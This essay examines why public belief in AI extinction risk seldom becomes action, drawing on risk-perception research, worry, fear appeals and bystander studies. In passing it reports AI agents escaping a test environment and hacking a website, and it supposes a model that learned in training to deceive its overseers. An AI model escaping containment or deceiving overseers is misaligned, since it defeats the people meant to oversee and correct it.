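Whether a risk falls below the threshold also depends on the period used to state it. A flood with a 1% chance each year has a 22% chance of happening at least once in 25 years (1 − 0.99^25 ≈ 0.22). Slovic and colleagues (1985) make the same point about seat belts, which fewer than 20% of motorists then wore. A fatal accident happened about once in every 3.5 million car trips, so leaving the belt off for one trip might seem reasonable. Over a lifetime of about 40,000 trips, the chance of dying in a crash was about 1%, and the chance of at least one disabling injury was about a third. People asked to consider the lifetime figures were more favourable to seat belts than people asked to consider one trip.

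The same AI risk can look large or negligible depending on the period used to express it. A 10% chance over ten years, if spread evenly, is about 1% a year, or roughly 1 in 5,000 a week. Hubinger does not think the risk is evenly spread, since he considers the danger from existing models low. But someone could accept his figure for the decade and still feel every week that the risk that week was too small to matter.

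### People who pay nothing and people who overpay

Some people may overweight small probabilities while others ignore any below a threshold. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, tested this with real money. In their first experiment, participants bid for insurance against a $4 loss, with probabilities from 1% to 90%. Average bids were close to the expected loss at every probability except 1%, where bids formed two clusters, one at zero and the other far above the expected loss of 4 cents.

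The researchers then raised the loss to $40 and kept the probability at 1%, for an expected loss of 40 cents. The bids split again and stayed split through 50 rounds. An average hides this kind of split. If half of a group bids nothing and the other half bids $2, the average is $1, two and a half times the expected loss. A researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that people overweight the risk, even though half of them ignored it.

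Tversky and Kahneman's 25 students showed a trace of the same division. Twenty-two fitted the overall pattern, and the other three mostly preferred to risk rare losses. *High impact low probability events* (McMillan, Pescaroli and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on disaster planning, likewise reports that people either overestimate how often such events happen or dismiss them entirely.

*Risk Preferences in Small and Large Stakes*, by Collier, Schwartz and colleagues, studied the flood insurance policies of more than 100,000 households. Over 94% chose one of the two lowest of six deductibles, to limit what they would pay themselves after a flood, and 77% insured their homes for at least the full replacement cost. Standard economic models can explain these choices only if the households are extremely averse to risk. These households aren't typical of the public, since they had already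 decided to buy insurance, but their choices fit the laboratory finding that people who take a rare loss seriously tend to take it very seriously.

*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (2012) reports the experiment closest to the case of AI, because some participants did not know the exact odds. The experiment used large sums of money and very small probabilities. Many people would pay nothing for insurance, whether or not they knew the odds, and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the odds were vague, fewer people refused to pay and the rest offered more. Among those facing vague odds, their level of worry mattered much more than how likely they thought the loss was. A thousandfold increase in the probability had almost no effect on what they would pay.

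One implication is that if vague odds work the same way outside the laboratory, disagreement between experts should make people more cautious about AI on average rather than lead them to dismiss the risk. Another is that persuading people that extinction is more likely may do little to increase their worry, even though researchers argue at length about whether the chance is 1% or 20%. That would fit The Argument's poll, in which voters who thought extinction likely were hardly more inclined than other voters to put AI among their top two issues.

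### Described risks and experienced risks

Participants in most of these experiments read the odds. In ordinary life, people more often learn about dangers from experience, and then they tend to give rare events too little weight. Psychologists call this difference the description-experience gap. In a 2004 demonstration by Ralph Hertwig and colleagues, some participants read the possible outcomes and their probabilities, while others had to learn them by pressing buttons that produced one outcome per press. Those who read the odds chose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they were, while those who pressed buttons chose as if rare outcomes were less likely. A 2018 meta-analysis of many such experiments by Dirk Wulff and colleagues confirmed the gap but found that its size depends on the kind of choice people face.

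Small samples explain much of why people misjudge rare events. If an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance on each occasion, about 95% of people will not have seen it after 50 occasions (0.999^50), and they might conclude that it never happens. The other 5% will usually have seen it once, and might think it twenty times as common as it is. A person needs 693 occasions to be more likely than not to see it at least once. Experience can therefore lead a large group to dismiss a risk and a small group to fear it too much, even if everyone reasons sensibly from what they have seen.

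Sampling is only part of the explanation. In a second study, Goyal and Miyapuram showed students the probabilities and the results of their choices. Even with the exact odds, the students now gave losses too little weight and took risks at both small and large probabilities. The study had only 24 participants, but it suggests that seeing a run of outcomes can override stated odds. However, in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020) found across six experiments that messages stating the chance of a loss over a longer period still had an effect when people decided repeatedly and saw the results.

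Bad drivers speed and follow too closely, arrive safely trip after trip, and wrongly conclude that they are unusually skilful. Similarly, people who use AI every day have thousands of uneventful conversations with a chatbot, which make it feel safe. Those conversations are good evidence about that chatbot, but not about a superintelligence, because none of them was with one.

Extinction is the extreme case because nobody can have experienced it. Anyone who looks back at human history will find that humanity has survived so far, whether the risk was tiny or quite large, because otherwise nobody would be there to look. Survival is therefore a poor guide to the danger. Societies, however, have broken down before, and survivors wrote about it, so we can learn something from the historical record about how often that happens. For extinction and permanent loss of control, people have only descriptions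 to go on, and the research suggests two quite different responses to these. While people are reading about an AI that releases engineered diseases, they may well give the scenario too much weight. A week later, after returning to lives in which nothing of the kind has happened, they may give it too little.

A smaller incident can make a danger seem more real, but it can also reassure people. In the Dutch COVID-19 survey, people who had caught the virus, or knew someone who had, thought infection more likely. But those who had caught it and barely felt ill expected milder consequences than people who had never had it. They had learned something about their own health, but it is less clear what people should learn from a minor AI accident. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face's website, some readers probably saw a warning of what a more capable system could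 do, and others saw that an AI had escaped and no catastrophe had followed.

### How bad extinction seems

People can also misjudge how severe a disaster would be. *Insights into Flood Risk Misperceptions of Homeowners in the Dutch River Delta* (Mol, Botzen and colleagues, 2020) compared the beliefs of 1,848 homeowners with official estimates. Many of the homeowners greatly overestimated the probability of a flood but underestimated how high the water would rise. Telling them that floods were more likely than they thought would have been false, and it would not have corrected their beliefs about the water level. Someone who calls it "somewhat likely" that AI will destroy humanity might similarly be picturing something much less severe than everyone dying.

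Even when the number of deaths is explicit, each further death seems to count for less. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman on a disease that is expected to kill 600 people. Under one programme, 400 people would die for certain. The other had a one in three chance that nobody would die and a two in three chance that all 600 would. The expected number of deaths is 400 in both cases, yet 78% of respondents chose the gamble. They would make that choice if each death after the first 400 mattered less to them, so that 600 deaths seemed less than one and a half times as bad as 400.

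That is not the only possible reason, because people also give less than full weight to a probability of two thirds. The wording also mattered a great deal, since 72% preferred the certain outcome when the researchers described the same programmes by the number of lives saved. Slovic and colleagues also observe, though not from an experiment, that we may be strongly averse to catastrophic loss of life yet no more moved by a plane crash that kills 500 people than by one that kills 300. If our feelings stop growing stronger after a few hundred deaths, the end of humanity would move us no more than a bad pandemic.

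For *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber put a question from the philosopher Derek Parfit to members of the public in Britain and the United States. They asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Nearly everybody agrees that these go from best to worst. The researchers wanted to know whether people see a greater difference between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

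Most people thought the step from no catastrophe to 80% of people dead was worse than the step from 80% dead to extinction. They were right if only deaths count, since in a world of 8 billion people the first step kills 6.4 billion and the second 1.6 billion. Parfit thought the second step was much worse, because survivors could rebuild, while extinction would also end a future that might be many times longer than humanity's past.

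More participants judged extinction uniquely bad when the question was about an animal species, when people became infertile instead of being killed, or when the researchers prompted them to think about long-term consequences. Most agreed that extinction was uniquely bad if humanity would otherwise have an extremely good future. So the usual answer seems to come largely from a focus on the immediate deaths, and less from a settled view that future generations do not matter. Some philosophers do hold that view, or one close to it, and argue that never being born harms nobody.

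This disagreement matters for how much a society should spend on preventing extinction in particular, but it does little to justify ignoring the danger. Even a person who gives no weight to future generations has 8 billion living people to consider, and can see without Parfit's argument that their deaths would be worse than high grocery prices. The participants who did not find extinction uniquely bad still thought that humanity should prevent it.

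Other research suggests that severity strongly affects how the public sees hazards with certain features. In the studies that Slovic and colleagues reviewed in 1985, experts rated a technology's risk largely by how many people it kills in a year. Laypeople also considered whether it could cause a catastrophe, threaten future generations or inspire dread. Opponents of nuclear power knew that it had killed few people, but they feared what one accident might do. An AI catastrophe has nearly all these features, which makes its low place among public concerns more surprising.

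But dreadful features are not enough to attract attention. People who lived below large dams generally showed little concern about warnings that the dams could fail. In 1985, the researchers thought genetic engineering might face the same opposition as nuclear power if it "somehow seizes public attention", but they could not predict whether it would. By then, the accident at Three Mile Island had persuaded many people that worse nuclear accidents could follow, though it may not have injured any member of the public. Coxon's resignation brought AI a large audience, but through a warning rather than an accident.

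### From insurance to AI

Students' choices in urn experiments are not a direct guide to how the public responds to AI. The students were usually risking a few dollars or nothing, on odds that nobody disputed, in games they could play again. Someone who loses $40 in one round can win it back or learn from the loss, but nobody could recover from extinction or be compensated for it by insurance. People also disagree about how likely extinction is. The 2012 insurance experiment comes closer because its odds were vague, but its participants did not have to judge whether the people quoting the odds were mistaken or trying to sell them something.

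An even larger difference is that many people, including over half of the adults in YouGov's 2025 survey, do not regard an AI catastrophe as improbable. A threshold of concern cannot explain why these people give AI a low priority, unless they think almost all the danger is far in the future or did not answer seriously. Probability weighting cannot explain it either. A person who thinks the chance is 50% may treat it as 45%, but a 45% chance of everyone's death should still worry her more than inflation does.

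People who think the danger is remote are more plausibly applying a threshold, below which they treat a small probability as zero. They may be choosing not to think about the danger, even if they describe this as disbelief. "That's never going to happen" can mean that the chance is zero or that it is too small to bother with. Someone who means the latter might still agree that a government should prepare for the danger, just as a homeowner who never thinks about floods can still want engineers to inspect the dike.

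For people who do believe in the danger, it may matter more that every player in the experiments could eliminate the loss by paying a premium. People place a special value on eliminating a danger. Slovic and colleagues asked students about two vaccines, each of which would cut the chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. When the vaccine halved the risk from a single disease, 40% said they would get it. When it gave complete protection against one of two equally common strains and none against the other, 57% did. The benefit was the same, but the second version let people feel they had dealt with something completely. Someone frightened by Hubinger's warning can't eliminate the risk. At most, she can join a campaign that might lead to a law that might reduce it by an amount nobody can measure.

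## Why belief in a danger often leads to no action

Suppose a woman read Coxon's post in September and believed it. To act on it, she had to keep it in mind after she put her phone down, form some idea of how the harm would come about, stay alarmed while everyone around her carried on as usual, and find something to do that seemed worth doing. If half of the people who reach each of these steps get past it, only about 6% get past all four (0.5⁴ = 0.0625). The one-half figure is invented, and in real life the steps overlap, but the example shows how a belief that most people hold can lead very few of them to act, even when no single obstacle is very large.

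### Attention and worry

In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, the psychologist Elke Weber (2006) asked why global warming alarmed climate scientists so much more than it alarmed everyone else. Part of her answer was the "finite pool of worry", the idea that when people grow more worried about one danger, they grow less worried about others. She traced the idea to work by Linville and Fischer in 1991. Kunreuther and Slovic described a similar "finite reservoir of concern".

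Her main evidence came from Argentine farmers, who made planting decisions for two imagined seasons and rated how much they worried about politics, the weather, the cost of supplies and crop prices. When the second season came with a forecast of bad weather, the farmers worried more about the weather but less about politics, although nothing political had changed. If worry works like this, someone whose rent has just gone up will worry less about superintelligence.

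The COVID-19 pandemic allowed a much bigger test, because people in whole countries had a new worry within weeks. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and again in June 2020, three months into lockdown. Concern about climate change hardly changed, though it should have dropped sharply if people have a finite pool of worry. Answers to three of four questions about how serious it was did not change significantly, and the average answer to the fourth, about the threat to respondents and their families, fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

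People did talk about climate change less during the pandemic. The word "climate" appeared in 0.145% of British tweets in the year before the pandemic and in 0.064% from March to August 2020. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022) found in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* that people in the United States shared 80% fewer links about climate change on Facebook as the virus spread in spring 2020. Sharing recovered briefly in the autumn, when wildfires put the subject back in the news.

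*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found the same split in data from the United States, Italy and China. As people became more worried about COVID-19, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. Weber worked on the study, which provides some of the best evidence against her own hypothesis. An early version, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), reported that people whose worry about the virus increased tended to become more worried about climate change too.

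Not everyone reads the evidence this way. Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* describes research by Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh, who found less fear and anger in tweets about climate change when COVID-19 was at its worst, and concluded that the pool of worry is finite. But tweets only show what people chose to post, and the people posting about the climate during the pandemic may not have been the same ones as before. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* found that people saw air pollution as less of a health risk in 2022 than in 2018 and 2019, but its survey questioned different people each time and switched from face-to-face interviews to an online form. The British panel is better evidence because it followed the same individuals. It isn't conclusive either, since school strikes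 and the Extinction Rebellion protests took place between its two surveys and could have offset any drop in concern caused by the pandemic.

People's attention seems to be limited, but their capacity for worry may well not be. If so, someone could stay as worried about extinction from AI as she ever was but think about it less, because work, children and prices take up her day. She would still report that worry when a pollster named the danger, which roughly fits the gap the polls show between belief and priority. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) describes something similar after the warnings of 2023, when people began using AI for work, for school and to plan their children's birthday parties, and stopped talking about the end of the world. That account is an impression, though, and it predates Coxon's post by six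 months.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tests a version of the finite pool on AI. It examines whether talk of extinction distracts people from problems such as bias and misinformation, as Ball and other critics fear. In three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

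Reading about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It had no consistent effect on concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction thought those harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten, but the effect did not reappear in the third and largest experiment. So worrying about one danger from AI doesn't seem to make people worry less about another, at least in the minutes after they read a headline.

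Everyday worries may displace concern about extinction, but the experiments don't test this possibility, which matters most here. To test it, researchers would have to make people think about their rent and then ask them about AI. A participant can also rate every danger a ten even though she doesn't have time to act on them all.

### Looking away

People sometimes ignore a danger because they don't want to think about it. *Appeal to fear in health care* recounts three defensive reactions to subjects that make people anxious, which the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach identified in 1953. Some people stop paying attention. Others become aggressive towards the messenger and reject the arguments. Still others forget what they heard, lose interest in the topic or persuade themselves that the threat is small.

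All of these would be easy to find among people who dismiss AI catastrophe scenarios, but people who had weighed the arguments and found them weak would behave in much the same way. Someone who calls Coxon a publicity-seeker might be protecting himself from fear, or he might just believe it. We can't tell which from the dismissal alone, and assuming fear is a bit too convenient for anyone issuing a warning.

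Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, favour the first explanation. They work for organisations that want the public to demand regulation of AI, and they argue that messages about extinction are a poor way to achieve this, partly because of terror management theory. The theory holds that reminders of death make people cling to what they already believe and push the reminder away. A slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" would therefore catch people's attention but then make them defensive.

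The research behind this theory concerns reminders of death other than AI, such as conversations about cancer care. For AI, Trippenbach and colleagues point to how very few people search online for "AI extinction", despite years of prominent warnings. Avoidance would explain that, but so would indifference, or having already read the warnings in the newspaper. Oliver's gym trainers also brought up the end of the world themselves, and people don't usually bring up a subject they can't bear to think about.

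Better evidence of avoidance comes from people who admit to it. In a 2023 essay in the magazine The Point, a writer describes a phone call with a friend who had given up medical training to work on pandemics and AI. The friend put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at roughly 10% and was considering not saving for retirement. The writer found it hard to believe that AI seriously threatens humanity, and put this down partly to wishful thinking, partly to not fully grasping the situation and partly to a distaste for the sort of people who worry about AI. Only the first is avoidance. One person's account can't show how common this mixture is, but it suggests that it may be a mistake to ask whether someone is avoiding the danger or honestly doubting it, since the same person can easily do both.

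Looking away also has some merit. Oliver contrasts his trainers with the poet Philip Larkin, who could not stop thinking about death. Oliver thinks the fear spoiled the years Larkin had.

### A picture of the harm

People may pay attention to a warning and still be unable to picture the danger. Weber argues that feelings, especially fear and dread, drive people to protect themselves far more than calculation does, and that abstract descriptions don't produce much feeling. People think about distant events more abstractly than near ones. Someone invited to speak at a conference in two years thinks of it as a pleasant idea, but if the conference is on Monday, she thinks about packing and finishing her talk. Even a name can make a difference. Reports of "mad cow disease" frightened people more than reports that used the scientific name for the same illness.

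Extinction by AI is a very abstract danger. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that people have no experience of it and instead picture killer robots from films, which make the idea easier to imagine but harder to take seriously. They add that people tend to underestimate exponential growth. If an AI system's abilities doubled every four months, they would grow 64-fold in two years, but someone who extended the first doubling in a straight line would expect them to grow only sevenfold. That person would find a scenario in which AI improves itself at that pace absurd. This would be a mistake only if AI's abilities really do grow like that, and if they don't, the straight-line forecast is closer to the truth.

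People do have a clear picture of some AI failures. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 Americans short scenarios in which a fictional chatbot went wrong. Participants were widely aware of failures that show up in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts. They were often unaware of failures that begin earlier, in how developers collect data or decide to release a product. The scenarios covered everyday harms, so applying the result to catastrophe is a guess, but it seems a reasonable one. A model that had learned to deceive its overseers would have gone wrong in training, where users can't see it, and its answers might look normal.

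Trippenbach and colleagues ran the most direct test of which messages about AI move people, surveying 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. They wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling.

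Jobs ranked first among the themes, followed by children. Existential risk came last overall and was worst or second-worst for most groups, though it placed fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. An AI-designed plague could kill as many people as a rogue superintelligence, so the size of the disaster can't be what puts people off. People may find a weapon easier to imagine. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest a simpler reason, that global security was already on people's minds.

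This kind of test can only rank messages against each other. The ranking could have been the same whether every message would have led people to contact their representatives or none would. The wording of a single message can also lower a theme's score when the theme has only three messages. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message about an AI therapist, and would otherwise have scored about average. What people find compelling in a survey is also a poor guide to what they do. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

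A vivid picture of a danger may not be enough to make people act. When Oliver was fifteen, he and his parents watched *Threads*, a BBC drama about a nuclear attack on Sheffield. He still remembers the melting milk bottles, but the next morning his parents hurried him out of the door and he went to double maths. Trippenbach and colleagues say that *The Day After*, a 1983 American film about a nuclear attack, did change public opinion and policy. They think it worked because many viewers remembered the Second World War and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. Viewers of a film about AI would have no comparable memories.

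### Cues from other people

Oliver went to school that morning partly because everyone else did. Bibb Latané and John Darley studied this effect in 1968. They asked students to fill in questionnaires in a waiting room and then let smoke into it. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke within four minutes.

Groups of three students, none of whom knew what was going on, reported the smoke much less often. According to a textbook from the college CNM, someone had reported it within four minutes in only 12% of these groups. In five of the eight groups nobody ever did, even when smoke filled the room. If three people each had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke and ignored one another, at least one would report it 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). Gizmodo gives the same figure for what the researchers expected. The actual rate was three groups in eight, or 38%. Eight groups is a small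 sample, but chance alone would almost never produce a shortfall that large.

In another version, the other people in the room were working for the researchers, who had told them to glance at the smoke, shrug and carry on. Weird Universe's *The Smoke-Filled Room* reports that only one student in ten raised the alarm, while the other nine kept working on their questionnaires for the full six minutes.

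*Bystander Apathy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the two usual explanations for inaction. One is pluralistic ignorance, in which each person tries to look calm while checking how others are reacting, sees only calm faces, and concludes that there is no emergency. The other is diffusion of responsibility, in which people recognise an emergency but leave it to somebody else. Everybody would be a bystander to an AI catastrophe, and FORRT's *Bystander Effect* says that, according to Latané and Darley, both effects grow stronger as more people are present.

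Being with others also made students slower to notice the smoke. Those alone noticed it in about five seconds, while in the groups more than 20 seconds passed before anyone did.

Oliver's train carriage is much like the waiting room. Passengers who have all read the same headline see one another reading novels and watching cat videos, and each might take the others' calm as a sign that the headline is overblown. Taking cues from other people is reasonable, since they may know something we don't, but it goes wrong when everyone is calm because everyone else is. If forty passengers are merely copying one another, their calm amounts to barely one piece of evidence, rather than the forty it would be if each had thought about the matter.

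But the public's situation differs from the students' in several ways. No one told the students in the waiting room what the smoke was, whereas Coxon and Hubinger have said emphatically that they think the danger from AI is real. The public has also had years, rather than six minutes among strangers, and people talk to their friends and can read in the newspaper that most Americans are concerned. If pluralistic ignorance were the main obstacle, publishing the polls should have largely removed it. The biggest difference is that the students knew exactly what to do, since they only had to walk into the corridor and tell someone.

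Diffusion of responsibility may explain the public's inaction better, because it doesn't require people to be wrong about what others think. But the evidence on AI is mixed. Li and colleagues found that many participants wanted users and the public, as well as governments and companies, to deal with AI's risks. They also cite a survey by David and colleagues in which American adults assigned more responsibility for governing AI to governments and individuals than to corporations. People who give these answers don't see the problem as entirely someone else's responsibility, at least in principle.

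The idea that other people's calm keeps the public from acting on AI is so far an inference from the experiment with smoke in a waiting room. A survey could test it by asking people how worried they are about AI and how worried they think their neighbours are. If most people underestimated their neighbours' worry, and became more willing to act when they learned the truth, the experiment would be a good model of how the public responds to AI.

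Cues from other people can also raise alarm. The essayist in The Point had read several books about the dangers of AI and treated them as intellectual exercises, but describes a physical reaction to hearing the same thing from a trusted friend ("stomach curls and constricts"). The friend knew the field and had often been right, so the essayist decided to believe that disaster was more likely than they had thought. The essayist then asked what to do about it and had no answer.

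### Efficacy and fear

The communication researcher Kim Witte developed the extended parallel process model, a well-known account of how people respond to frightening messages. As *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat* explains, people first judge the threat, including how severe it is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial, they ignore the message. If it frightens them, they then judge efficacy, or whether they could do anything about it.

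The second judgement determines how people respond. Those who think they can deal with the danger try to do so, which Witte calls danger control. Those who think they can't are still frightened, so they try to manage the fear instead, by denying the threat, avoiding the subject or resenting whoever brought it up. Witte calls this fear control. For example, a villager who hears that the river is rising will drive to higher ground if he has a car. If he has no way out, he may decide that the forecasters always exaggerate.

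If Witte is right, warnings about AI could backfire. A warning that raises a reader's estimate of the chance of extinction from 1% to 20%, but offers her nothing to do about it, may push her towards dismissing the danger as nonsense. Some of the disbelief that pollsters measure would then come from feeling helpless.

Fear appeals, which try to change behaviour by describing a threat, work better than this suggests. *Misinformation lingers in memory*, a study of ways to promote vaccination, summarises two meta-analyses. An early one by Witte and Allen found that fear appeals can change behaviour, at least if people believe they can protect themselves. A more comprehensive one by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues in 2015 looked for circumstances in which fear appeals backfire, and still concluded that they generally improve attitudes, intentions and behaviour. They seem to work best when they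 ask people to do something once, such as get a vaccination, rather than keep it up for years.

Researchers still disagree about whether fear appeals work. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* notes that Kok and colleagues think they work only in very rare cases, and that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention supports them while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective. In one study, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed people pictures of sick children to encourage vaccination, but the pictures strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

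People disagree about whether fear appeals work partly because they define success differently. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions, but only one of the 54 measured what people did. In that study, Sato and Takasaki showed people a flipchart about tetanus, with or without a frightening message, and found no detectable difference in the share who got vaccinated. A meta-analysis by Kim and Hunter found a correlation of 0.64 between attitudes and intentions, so attitudes account for only about 41% of the variation in intentions (0.64²), and people then have to act on those intentions.

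*The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* discusses a theory by Roy Baumeister and colleagues that would explain why fear often fails to produce action. They think fear mainly helps people learn from what they have just done. A driver who overtakes on a bend and nearly hits a lorry is frightened, goes over the mistake and resolves not to repeat it. Somebody frightened by an article about superintelligence has made no mistake to learn from, so there is no particular behaviour for them to avoid next time.

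The Tannenbaum meta-analysis doesn't prove that frightening people about AI works. Fear appeals in health usually come with a remedy that one person can use, such as an injection or a seat belt. Witte's gloomy prediction is about people who have no such remedy, and an average over messages that mostly offer one is weak evidence about them. The prediction sounds plausible for AI, but that doesn't establish it. We need a case in which people heard a frightening argument about AI, with no easy remedy, and someone recorded what they thought before and after.

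### The Harvard survey

On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then put questions and counterarguments to him for 35 minutes before the audience had its turn. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports 89 audience members' estimates, before and after the event, of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded.

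The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) didn't change their answer, while 29 people raised it and 6 lowered it. The rise was largest among people who had heard little about the subject before.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
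| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

If a frightening message without a remedy made people deny the threat, some of the newcomers should have lowered their estimates. None did, but this is only weak evidence against Witte's prediction, because people inclined to avoid the subject were unlikely to attend a talk with that title. This audience's initial estimates averaged 50.5%, whereas AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%. The Harvard question also told people to assume that nobody would restrain the companies, which probably raised their answers.

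The results call for caution for other reasons too. The comparison leaves out 40 of the 129 people who filled in the first survey because they have no matching second one, and anyone who left early in disgust or distress would be among those 40. Those who stayed had just listened to a persuasive speaker and may have felt some pressure to agree, even anonymously. Soares was the speaker and also co-wrote the results. The fall among the experts comes from just two of the ten. Because respondents chose from seven ranges, moving up one range could add as much as 20 points.

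The survey is still useful because it shows how far believing in a danger can be from the harder step of acting on it. Before Soares spoke, 93% of respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, 73% of them strongly. By the end, 85% agreed strongly. Kestin and Soares asked about belief, confidence and priority, but not about whether anyone planned to act. It would have been good to know whether the newcomers, whose estimates rose by 12 points, had done anything about the risk a month later, such as writing to a legislator.

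### Feeling in control

On Witte's account, whether they wrote would depend on whether they thought it would help. There is less evidence on how much control people feel they have over AI than on how much they fear it. Trippenbach and colleagues draw on a June 2025 Seismic Foundation survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. They report that respondents saw AI and technological change as something that "happens to them", and that this feeling of powerlessness added to their sense of grievance. They give no percentage, and the finding concerns AI in general, so it can't show that people feel helpless about extinction in particular. But people who feel they have no say over whether their employer buys a chatbot are unlikely to feel they have a say over superintelligence.

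The essayist in The Point writes that climate change at least has "the virtue of clarity", because people know why it is happening and how to do their bit, however small. With AI, the essayist finds it immensely hard to know what anyone could do, and "one feels blank in the face of a flat, enormous possibility". Witte's model might predict denial in this situation, but the essayist accepted the danger without acting on it and went for a run, much as Oliver did his shoulder presses three years later.

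Neither of them fits neatly into danger control or fear control. Both seem to have accepted that the danger might be real, found nothing to do about it and carried on as usual. This might be a very mild form of avoidance. Or they may have judged correctly that they could do nothing useful, in which case it would be wrong to classify their inaction as a response to fear.

People who do act on a risk that worries them tend to take only one step, even when further steps would help. Weber calls this the single action bias, and it presumably happens because the first step relieves the worry. Radiologists who find one abnormality in an X-ray often stop looking and miss others. In the early 1990s, farmers worried about climate change would alter how they farmed, change how they priced their crops, or lobby the government, but hardly any did more than one of these. The farmers may have had better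 reasons than Weber allows, since someone who has already protected himself in one way has less to gain from a second. That reasoning wouldn't apply to someone whose one step was to sign a petition about AI, because a single signature barely reduces the danger. More than 30,000 people signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and it would be interesting to know how many of them did anything more.

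## The argument that the warnings do not deserve belief

Distraction and helplessness can explain why people do nothing about a warning only if those people believe it. Others think the warning is false, and they may have good reasons. Oliver's gym trainers had one, which was that there is always a scare.

### Failed predictions

People have been predicting the end of the world for thousands of years, and it has not ended. Robbins adds that the people who predict it tend to be powerful. In 1009, when a Viking army threatened England, King Æthelred ordered three days of national fasting and prayer, and the army went on to burn Oxford. Five years later Wulfstan, the Archbishop of York, preached that the world was "nearing the end". Robbins argues that it was mostly the elite who had such visions, because ordinary people were busy coping with the warlords who reached their villages. He sees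 the same division in Britain in 2026. A group of lords, MPs and the Bishop of Hereford had written to the prime minister that AI could kill everyone within a decade, while AI had yet to feature in the Ipsos Issues Index, a survey in which people name their own concerns.

The claim about elites is a weak reason to dismiss the warnings. It fits the British survey, but more than half of American adults told YouGov that AI would probably destroy humanity, so the belief is not confined to an elite. The first warnings about the ozone layer also came from a small educated group, and they were correct.

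The record of failure is better evidence. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating the chance that something will happen next time from how often it has happened before:

chance next time = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

Here n is the number of past trials and s is the number of times the thing happened. If 100 prophets have predicted extinction and all of them were wrong, the next one has a 1 in 102 chance of being right, or about 1%. So a long run of false alarms is a good reason to treat a figure like Hubinger's with suspicion, but it doesn't bring the chance close to zero. The rule also applies only if all the prophets had equally good grounds. Wulfstan reasoned from the sins of the English, so his failure is very weak evidence against someone who reasons from the behaviour of software.

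A stronger and well-known reply is that the failed predictions of extinction were bound to fail, since nobody would be left to look back on a correct one. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom developed this argument in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). "Anthropic" here refers to the conditions that must hold for anyone to be around to observe them, not to the AI company.

Imagine 1,000 inhabited planets, each of which has a 50% chance of suffering a certain kind of disaster. The disaster kills everyone 90% of the time. About 500 planets suffer it, and 50 of those still have inhabitants afterwards. Together with the 500 lucky planets, that leaves 550 with someone to write history, and only 50 of these, or 9%, have the disaster in their records. Historians who took the records at face value would put the chance at 9% when it was really 50%. In general, if the disaster has probability P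 and kills everyone with probability Q, the share of surviving planets that remember one is:

P(1 − Q) / (1 − PQ)

As Q approaches 1, this share falls to zero. If a disaster always kills everyone, every surviving planet has a spotless record.

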